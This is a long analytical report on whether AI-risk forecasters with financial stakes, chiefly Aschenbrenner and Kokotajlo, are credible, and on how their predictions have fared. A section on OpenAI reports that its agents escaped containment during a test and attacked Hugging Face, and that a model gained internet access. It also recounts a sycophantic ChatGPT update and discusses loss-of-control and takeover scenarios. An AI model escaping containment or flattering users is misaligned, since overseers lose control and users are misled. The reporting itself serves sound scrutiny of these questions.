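| Companies will spend up to a trillion dollars on one computing cluster | Chip, data-centre and power companies rise | Yes, very directly |
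| AI companies cannot keep their secrets from China | No obvious gain; could hurt Anthropic | Probably not |
| Nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence | No obvious gain; could lead to a pause in development | Probably not |
| The United States must stay ahead of China | A faster build-out and less chance of a pause | Yes |
| The government will take over much of the work | Suppliers might gain, while the owners of AI companies might lose out | Unclear |

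Aschenbrenner himself made the interest-rate point, telling Patel that explosive growth would lead companies to borrow enormous sums and make consumers less willing to save. He saw a serious chance that interest rates would exceed 10% after inflation by the end of the decade. He expected shares to fall if that happened, and he planned to bet against bonds. He also said he would have to get "it right on nationalization".

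Readers should be most careful with his claims about the speed of progress and the size of the build-out. They have less reason to suspect a financial motive when he says that nobody can control a superintelligence, because a public that took this seriously might demand a pause. About half of the fund's money was in Anthropic in November 2026. If a pause halved the value of that stake, the fund would lose about a quarter of its money, not counting any losses on chips and data centres.

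However, Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should build superintelligence first and use its lead to make it safe. He did not call for a pause, and his plan would require most of the construction his fund was betting on. Warning that AI is dangerous does little to hurt an investor's returns if he also says the answer is to keep building. The warning might even help him if it convinces readers that the technology is powerful.

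His warning about security is the easiest to accept as sincere, because he first gave it inside OpenAI, before the fund existed, and so did not invent it for investors.

### The essay as a pitch

Several people who know Aschenbrenner have defended him for both publishing the essay and running the fund. His friend Sholto Douglas told Fortune that the fund was a "theory of change" and would give Aschenbrenner a credible voice in finance, because he was "literally putting [his] money where [his] mouth is".

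Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, called the essay "one of the most extraordinary documents I've ever read". He had no obvious financial reason to praise it. Duncan's praise is harder to assess because he was an investor and adviser, though he conceded that Aschenbrenner "could yet be proven wrong".

The harshest criticism of Aschenbrenner came from people who worry about AI risk. A former OpenAI governance researcher told Fortune that some of them "basically think he sold out" by turning arguments for caution into a sales pitch. Another former OpenAI researcher said Aschenbrenner either no longer thought extinction was a serious risk or was "arguably being disingenuous". Another possibility is that he thinks the risk is serious but solvable, and that a rich and well-connected investor can do more about it than a poor one. He told Patel something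 close to this.

A third former researcher said many people agreed with Aschenbrenner's arguments but disapproved of his raising money from AGI hype, "even if the hype is justified". This is a criticism of his ethics, and a reader could accept it without changing her mind about whether AGI is near.

The most careful objection came from chanamessinger, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good. Chanamessinger argued that the fund's investors would profit from faster progress towards AGI, which would give Aschenbrenner a reason to favour speed over safety, and that the backers seemed more interested in economic growth than in the dangers of AI. In Aschenbrenner's defence, chanamessinger mentioned that he had turned down OpenAI equity and might use his profits to support work on AI safety. Chanamessinger also suggested that the essay's influence on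 governments would probably matter more than the fund.

That objection is about what the fund might lead him to do later. An author can write a sincere essay, raise money on it and then find it hard to change his mind, because revising his forecast would cost his investors billions. Aschenbrenner seemed aware of a version of this problem. He told Patel that people who state a position publicly tend to cling to it, and that he wanted to remain willing to change his.

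Max Read, a writer on technology and culture, attacked the essay itself in *A new A.I. influencer is producing some of the most criminal charts*, calling one of its graphs "annoyingly fake and disingenuous". Whether a graph is misleading doesn't depend on whether its author runs a fund, so a critic can show that it is misleading without asking who profits from it.

Some critics feared that the forecast would help make itself true. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement told Fortune that talk of a "race to AGI" becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that a fund of this size was "meaningfully providing capital". In *As AI bubble warnings mount, a 23-year-old’s $1.5 billion hedge fund*, Goldman wrote that "belief itself has become a form of capital". If investors believe that companies will build enormous data centres, the companies can raise the money to do so. A forecast of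 the build-out is partly a prediction about what people will believe, and an influential essay can make it more accurate, whereas whether anyone can control a superintelligence does not depend on what investors think.

### What happened when analysts and short sellers had a stake

Financial researchers have long tested whether people with a stake give worse advice. Roni Michaely and Kent Womack's *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999) compared two groups of analysts who recommended buying shares in companies that had recently listed on the stock market. One group worked for the banks that had managed the listings, earned fees from these companies and hoped to earn more. The other worked for banks with no such ties.

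The shares that the conflicted analysts recommended did worse, both before and after the recommendation. Investors seemed to suspect a bias, because prices rose less on these analysts' recommendations than on others. But they did not fully allow for it, and those who followed the advice earned poorer returns.

The conflicted analysts may have been sincere. After a bank has spent months preparing a company for the stock market, its staff may come to believe their own sales pitch. A financial interest can therefore make even a sincere forecast less accurate, which is a useful warning for readers of Aschenbrenner. The analogy is imperfect because the analysts' employers earned fees whether or not the shares did well, while Aschenbrenner has most of his wealth invested in what he recommends.

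Activist short sellers are closer to Aschenbrenner's case. They bet against a company by selling borrowed shares, then publish a report accusing it of fraud or some other serious problem, and profit if the price falls. Like him, they have bet on their claims and gained a reason to spread them.

*How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* (Ljungqvist and Qian, 2016) found that reports by investors who are betting against a company can be informative. It studied small investors who put a lot of effort into investigating overvalued companies but could not afford to bet against them for long. By publishing their findings, they persuaded shareholders to sell, and the price fell towards the company's real worth. The investors did this research to make a profit, and the public would not otherwise have had it.

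In *Short and Distort* (2020), Joshua Mitts studied 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on medium-sized and large companies published between 2010 and 2017. Share prices typically fell after an attack and then rebounded sharply, as one would expect if the accusations were misleading. Mitts also found suspicious options trading around the attacks. An author who lost credibility could start again under a new name.

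The authors in both studies could profit from a fall in the price, but they differed in how easily readers could check their accusations and in whether they would suffer for being wrong. Publishing under his own name helps Aschenbrenner's credibility, since he would suffer for being wrong and could hardly start again under another name. But his forecasts are harder to check than a claim that a company has invented its sales, which an accountant can check. Nobody can yet check a claim about superintelligence in 2028, and the fund can buy and sell many times before then.

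### Paying people who prove wrongdoing

Governments sometimes pay whistleblowers, which might seem to make their claims less believable too. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied the effects of such payments and identified who had exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees had exposed about 17% of them, more than either auditors or the SEC.

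Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Health companies often sell to the government, and a US law called the False Claims Act lets an employee who exposes fraud against the government keep a share of the money recovered. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, but the gap suggests that money brings forward people who would otherwise have stayed quiet. Employees had good reason to stay quiet, since in 82% of the cases where the employee's name was known, the person was fired, left under pressure or had their job significantly changed.

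Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked more closely at why people come forward. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 15 industries and the years 1978 to 2020. For each case, they collected 58 pieces of information from interviews and news reports.

| What they looked for | Share of the 30 whistleblowers |
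|---|---|
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Held a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Gained in their career | 17–30% |
| Tried to stay anonymous | 13% |

The ranges reflect cases where the evidence was unclear. The motives add up to more than 100% because many people had several. An employee can be outraged by a fraud, dislike her boss and hope for a reward all at once. Beri and Baker found only one person who might have acted solely for money, Harry Markopolos, who correctly reported that Bernard Madoff was running an investment fraud.

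The 27% probably understates how much money could matter, since only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. But people still seem to act on moral motives when rewards are available. Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 people who reported drug companies and could claim 15–25% of the money recovered. Their top three stated motives were integrity, justice and altruism. People have an obvious reason to describe themselves this way, though. Beri and Baker tried to allow for that in their own cases by comparing several accounts of each.

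A more serious limitation is that their sample includes only people whose reports succeeded, so it cannot show how often the hope of a reward leads someone to make a false accusation. The sample is also small, at 30, and famous cases are unlikely to be typical, especially in terms of anonymity. Although the study does not show how to recognise a dishonest whistleblower, it is good evidence that honest ones can have mixed motives.

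The design of the reward programmes does more to deal with dishonesty. The SEC pays a whistleblower only if a tip leads to a penalty, and the award is 10–30% of that penalty. Tips rarely lead to an award. In the 2024 fiscal year the SEC received about 24,980 tips and paid 47 people, mostly for tips from earlier years.

Suppose an employee reports a fraud that would bring a $50 million penalty. She could get between $5 million and $15 million if investigators prove it, and nothing if they do not. Suppose also that a fund manager owns $50 million of shares and publishes a forecast that pushes their price up by 10%. If he sells, he makes $5 million, even if the forecast later turns out to be wrong.

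The success of whistleblower rewards is a poor argument for trusting forecasts by people who run funds. A whistleblower profits only if an independent body confirms what she said, while a fund manager can profit as soon as other investors believe him.

Such rewards also could not easily pay for most warnings about AI. Coxon accused nobody of breaking a law, and no regulator can penalise a company for a catastrophe that has not happened. A programme of the kind Beri and Baker propose would encourage employees to report that a company had broken an AI law, such as by hiding a failed safety test, but it would not reward someone for warning that the whole industry was going too fast.

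### A warner who bets against AI companies

An insider who bet against a lab would have the opposite interest from Aschenbrenner's. People have been able to bet against Anthropic's shares since the company listed in November 2026. Suppose a researcher resigns from Anthropic, pays $20,000 for one-month put options covering $400,000 of its shares, and then publishes a warning that the company's next model could kill thousands of people.

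If the shares fall by 15%, her options are worth $60,000 and she makes a $40,000 profit. She keeps it even if outside testers find two months later that the model is safe. If everyone ignores the warning and the shares do not fall, she loses her $20,000. She has risked her own money, but only on the prediction that her warning will frighten investors.

Suppose Aschenbrenner published the same warning while his fund held its $5 billion stake in Anthropic. If the stake fell 15%, the fund would lose $750 million. He would be much more believable than she would, although on most other questions about AI he is the one with a reason to exaggerate.

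She could make her warning more credible without giving up the bet. She could disclose the bet in the first paragraph, buy options that last two years, and promise not to sell them early. She would then profit only if the shares were still down after everyone had had time to investigate. Best of all, she could publish the test results that alarmed her, as the better short sellers do with their evidence, so that readers would hardly need to consider her motives.

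Her confidentiality agreement probably forbids that, though, and trading on the results before they are public could be illegal insider dealing. If she relies only on public information, she is no better informed than other investors, and they can learn little from her bet.

Betting against AI companies is a poor way for a former employee to show that she expects human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the winnings. She could make money from a smaller accident, a new law or public fear, but not from extinction.

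One way to bet on human extinction is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI will probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if it has not done so by January 1, 2030. Frightening the public doesn't help him in this bet, because no share price affects what he owes. But the bet amounts to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, and many people who don't fear AI borrow on worse terms. To show that he was confident of extinction by 2030, he would have had to borrow far more, at a rate that nobody who expected to repay would accept.

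## How the warners' predictions have turned out

Motives are only an indirect guide to whether a warning is true. Daniel Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner have published forecasts with dates, which anyone can compare with what happened. Jacob Coxon's warning about the end of the decade is three months old, so it is too early to judge.

The warners made predictions about how fast AI will advance, how the companies will behave, and whether the result will be catastrophic. By December 2026 there was a good deal of evidence about the speed of progress, some about the companies' behavior, and none that could settle whether the result will be catastrophic.

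### Kokotajlo's 2021 story about 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT launched, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story about AI. He wrote the most plausible account of 2022 he could think of, then wrote 2023 as if that account were true, and continued this way to 2026. He said he expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from the story.

The story diverged from reality less than he expected. In it, companies in 2022 turn text predictors into chatbots that are fun but unreliable. Later, models write notes to themselves while working on a problem. By 2025 the trend has shifted from making models bigger to letting them run longer before they answer, in what he called "bureaucracies" of AI programs that pass work to one another. In 2026 AI assistants become useful for serious work. That is close to the real sequence. Collier (2026) went through the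 story with him in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, and called the predictions "frighteningly accurate".

He also got a lot wrong. He thought new factories would end the chip shortage in 2024, but nearly all of them were late and the shortage got worse. He expected AI to master the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but an AI called Cicero played it well in 2022. He also thought companies would use games to train useful agents, but they used coding, mathematics and web research.

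His biggest mistake was about politics. In the story, AI-driven propaganda and censorship become so strong that by 2026 the internet has split into territories run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Kokotajlo told Collier that he was "probably just wrong about this overall", though he thought covert propaganda could be having effects that outsiders can't measure. The story also mentions Harris being elected in 2024, but Donald Trump won that election.

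The writer Scott Alexander was more generous. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right," then listed exceptions. Alexander was launching a new scenario he had written with Kokotajlo, so he had a reason to praise the old one. Kokotajlo himself said he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years, and that his statements about chip factories were too vague to grade properly.

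He wrote the story before he joined OpenAI, so neither inside access nor owning OpenAI shares can explain why the technical part was so good.

### *AI 2027* and the dates that moved

*AI 2027*, the newer scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, came out on April 3, 2025. In it, a leading company automates its coding and then its research during 2027, and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. It has far more numbers than the 2021 story, which makes its predictions easier to check.

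AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 scenario in February 2026. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, so ten months of predicted progress had taken a little over fifteen months. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who wrote it, raised the estimate to about 75% in July as more data came in.

The individual results varied a lot:

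- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's valuation was supposed to reach $500 billion in June 2025 and got there in October.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion.

Epoch AI helped analyse a survey in which people predicted AI progress during 2025. The respondents were also too optimistic about SWE-bench, expecting a score of 88% by the end of the year when the result was 81%. But they underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two, so Kokotajlo's group predicted revenue clearly better than they did.

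A critic at Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that the 65% relied heavily on benchmarks and data-centre construction. The group's own estimate of how much AI was speeding up software research at the labs, the measure closest to the scenario's main claim, was only 17% of what it had predicted. The objection is serious because the whole scenario depends on this speed-up. The group explained that it had since lowered its estimate of the initial speed-up. It did not pick the most flattering average, though, as an unweighted mean would have given 75% and the median 84%.

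*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, found events only about a month behind the scenario. But if five months of predicted progress took six, the lag at that pace would grow to more than six months by the scenario's ending.

Kokotajlo has changed his dates several times since, and partly changed what he was dating:

| When | Milestone | His forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the likeliest single year, but his median was later |
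| February 2026 | AI does all of a lab's coding | 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | A lab would rather fire all its human researchers than give up AI | Even chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The same | Probably 2027 |

The top row confuses people because a forecaster can give 2027 a 20% chance, and every other year less than that, and still think AGI will more likely than not arrive after 2028. The group added a note explaining this to the *AI 2027* scenario in November 2025, seven months after publishing it.

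The April change appears in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The November change was larger and came mainly from METR, the nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, took this to mean that AI alone was speeding progress up by 1.7 times, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, even Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model had given this less than a 4% chance.

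So the model's prediction was much too cautious. Others made the same mistake in 2026. In January, Planned Obsolescence (2026) forecast how long a software task AI could complete by the end of the year, and by early March it considered that forecast clearly too low. METR's estimate is uncertain, however. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and at 1.3, AI's own contribution would be only about 1.2 times.

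*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that people are changing their minds too fast. Anthropic may be moving faster partly because it has more chips for running experiments. Even if AI does take over AI research, it could still lack the data to become expert at everything else. METR's report has no evidence on that last point, which is the main disagreement between people who expect superintelligence soon and people who don't.

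Kokotajlo's forecast went from 2027 to 2029 and back within about twenty months, and a single report moved it by more than a year. Forecasters ought to change their dates when the evidence changes, but with swings this large, his dates are best read as having a margin of error of at least two years either way. If research is automated in 2027, he deserves credit for what he wrote in April 2025 and November 2026, and should lose some for what he wrote in February 2026.

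### Aschenbrenner's essay, two and a half years on

Aschenbrenner's main prediction was that models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He called this "strikingly plausible" in the essay's first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*.

This prediction has largely come true early for the engineer. AI writes most of the code at the leading labs, and AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also done research at the highest level in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859 (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, and Claude did more and more of the work towards the end.

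A computer can check a proof line by line, however, and AI does best on work that can be checked like that. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* compares how long the tasks are, in human working time, that AI completes half the time. On software tasks that are easy to check, that length is around 20 times greater than on METR's standard tests. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, it is two or three times shorter than on those tests, which makes a gap of 40 to 60 times between the two kinds of work. AI research involves choosing which experiments to run, and those choices are hard to check. As of December no lab had handed its research over to AI, though Aschenbrenner's prediction has a year left to come true.

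He has also been right so far about the scale of construction. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* he expected "many trillions of dollars" to go into chips, data centres and power before 2030, and American electricity production to grow by tens of percent. The money is arriving, but the electricity is slower. The Information reported in *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* that power for the most ambitious data centres is coming online much more slowly than companies announced. His estimate that a single cluster might need 100 gigawatts in 2030 looks especially high, since Anthropic, which was lobbying for faster construction, estimated in July 2025 that the whole American AI sector would need at least 50 by 2028.

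Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within one to two years. That period ended in June 2026 with no public proof of such a leak, though a successful theft might never become public. Lifland and colleagues, who do not share his investments, also have a low opinion of the labs' defences. They still think China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher.

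Aschenbrenner's predictions about politics and markets turned out worse than his predictions about technology. He expected freely available models to fall well behind as the leading labs kept their methods secret, but the best of them, which are Chinese, are only months behind. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's scorecard from May 2026, counts eight correct predictions about technology and infrastructure and eight failed ones about political economy. This doesn't mean Aschenbrenner is right half the time, since someone else could have picked a different sixteen. The tally is less useful than Dubach's explanation, which is that a single vivid story with dates works well for predicting things that follow steady trends, such as computing power, and badly for predicting elections and governments.

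In his November letter to investors, he predicts superintelligence in 2028, close to the date his 2024 essay implied. The letter also contains forecasts that will be easier to check. According to Dina, he expects gold and property to lose value.

Here are ten of the two men's claims, with misses as well as hits:

| Who and when | Claim | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2021 | In 2025, companies focus on running models longer, not making them bigger | They did, though some models also grew | Right |
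| Kokotajlo, August 2021 | In 2026, AI assistants work for serious economic tasks | Agents often finish day-long software tasks | Right |
| Kokotajlo, August 2021 | By 2026, AI propaganda splits the internet into rival territories | No such split | Wrong |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Wrong, too fast |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | Leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion | Right |
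| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | By 2027, AI can do an AI researcher's or engineer's work | AI writes most of the labs' code; people still run the research | On course |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Trillions of dollars for chips and power before 2030 | Spending is enormous; power is late | On course |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Labs leak key breakthroughs to China by mid-2026 | No public proof | Cannot be scored |
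| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Freely available models fade | The best are months behind | Wrong |
| Aschenbrenner, November 2026 | Superintelligence in 2028 | – | Too early |

### Whether OpenAI behaved as Kokotajlo feared

Kokotajlo wrote that he had lost confidence in OpenAI, but he set no date or test, so people can argue indefinitely about whether he was right. His narrower complaint, that safety procedures rarely slowed the company down, is easier to check.

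The record for 2025 mostly supports him. In April, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. It admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some of its expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, and that it had launched the update anyway because users in trials liked it. The same month, it allowed itself to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. But OpenAI also raised its official rating of its models' biological risk to "High" that year, which under its own rules required stronger protections.

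Events in 2026 provided stronger evidence both for and against the warners' predictions. During a test that summer, OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face. But the company then stopped some of its work, which Kokotajlo had said it hardly ever did. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules…* (2026). From September 20 to October 1 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

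OpenAI set out its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must argue in writing, with evidence, that a model is safe, and the company reviews each model before employees use it and again before release.

Pausing sets a company back in a race, so OpenAI's September pause is real evidence against Kokotajlo's view. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had stopped before anything went wrong, but the pause followed a containment failure. It lasted eleven days, and on the day it ended the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety staff. Outsiders also rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of how the new rules work. On balance, Kokotajlo seems to have been right about OpenAI as it was when he left in 2024,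 but it is less clear that he is right about it now.

His warning is also hard to score because criticism by former employees, including his own, may have helped push OpenAI into adopting stricter rules, which would have made the warning less accurate.

*AI 2027* makes more specific claims about companies, and two of them were too optimistic. It put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In its February review, the group put the real lead at zero to two months, which leaves less room to stop and test. The scenario also included no further unprompted incidents as alarming as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". The group listed this as only a possible counterexample because users had provoked some of it.

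### Why the fund's returns are a poor score

The returns of Aschenbrenner's fund are a poor measure of whether his essay was right. The fund was up 439% for the year at the end of June 2026 and then lost 65% in three months. Judging the essay by these returns would mean calling it brilliantly right in June and badly wrong in July, although nothing that happened in AI in between could justify such a change.

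An investor's return depends first on the price he pays. Suppose a chip maker earns $5 a share, and its shares cost $150 because most investors expect earnings to triple and the shares to trade at ten times earnings. An investor who buys at that price and correctly predicts that earnings will double to $10 a share still loses a third of his money, because at ten times earnings his shares are worth $100.

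Timing matters as much. Aschenbrenner's essay recalled early 2020, when a few people who understood exponential growth saw the pandemic coming. "All I could do is buy masks and short the market," he wrote, in a line Goldman quotes. A trader who bet against American shares in mid-February that year would have made a large profit by closing the bet in late March, but would have lost money by holding it until the end of August, because share prices had passed their old peak while the pandemic was still spreading.

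An investor who borrows can lose most of his money even when his forecast is correct. Suppose two investors correctly predict that a share will double within two years but fall 30% first. One invests $100 of his own and ends up with $200. The other invests $100 of his own and $200 of borrowed money, has to sell after the fall, and is left with $10 after repaying the loan.

Luck can also flatter a bad forecast, as the fund's early gains on Intel may have done.

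A better method is to have forecasters state probabilities and penalise them by the square of the error. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance gets a penalty of 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. If METR is right, the August model by Kokotajlo's group would get a penalty of at least 0.92, out of a maximum of 1, because it gave the 1.7-fold speed-up less than a 4% chance. The method can't score Aschenbrenner's statement that it is "strikingly plausible" AI will do researchers' work by 2027, because the statement gives no probability and he can reply that he only called it plausible if AI fails to do so.

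### What none of this shows about catastrophe

Kokotajlo's current warning is conditional. The host of *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduced him as someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years, and Kokotajlo corrected the description. He thinks people will probably lose control to AI systems that do not share their aims unless the companies slow down substantially. If governments force a slowdown and nothing terrible happens, that will not show whether he was right.

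His opponent in that conversation, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, gives a 10–20% chance that self-accelerating AI research will produce extreme superintelligence within three years, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They also disagree about how reassuring it is that today's models mostly behave well. A good record of predicting dates makes a forecaster more credible about the speed of AI progress, but hardly more credible about what the models' current behaviour implies.

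An outsider might think there is a 50% chance of superintelligence this decade and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it comes, which makes the overall chance of catastrophe 10%. If Kokotajlo's record persuades her that the chance of superintelligence is 90%, the overall chance nearly doubles, to 18%. That increase matters a great deal, but neither man's correct predictions give her a reason to change the 20%.

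Many people have now shortened their forecasts, but they were largely reacting to the same report from METR, so their forecasts are not separate confirmations that a catastrophe is coming. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the reactions. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, while many others remain sceptical.

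### The one who gave up money and the one who made it

Kokotajlo risked his savings and Aschenbrenner built a fund, yet their records look similar. Both did well at predicting the speed of AI progress and the money going into it, but badly at predicting politics. If profit had distorted Aschenbrenner's judgement, his technical forecasts would probably be worse than Kokotajlo's, or at least more exaggerated, and there is little sign of that. Their current dates are also close. Kokotajlo expects AI to take over AI research in 2027 and superintelligence to follow quickly, and Aschenbrenner expects it in 2028. They still disagree about whether to slow AI development.

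This comparison is weak evidence that giving up money goes with accuracy. Suppose it does, and people like Kokotajlo are right about a given question 60% of the time and people like Aschenbrenner 40%. The chance of finding Kokotajlo right and Aschenbrenner wrong would then be 36%. If money made no difference and each was right half the time, the chance would be 25%. So even if Kokotajlo proved right and Aschenbrenner wrong, that would favour the theory by less than 1.5 to 1.

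The two also did not form their views independently. They worked at OpenAI at the same time and extrapolated many of the same trends, so an unexpected change in those trends would have made both their predictions less accurate.

A forecast can also become famous because it was lucky. If a hundred people had each published a scenario in 2021 with a 2% chance of turning out as well as Kokotajlo's, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did, and that one would now be famous. Kokotajlo challenged anyone who held his scenario's errors against him to produce one of their own from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. Few people wrote anything comparable, probably far fewer than a hundred, which makes his result harder to attribute to chance.
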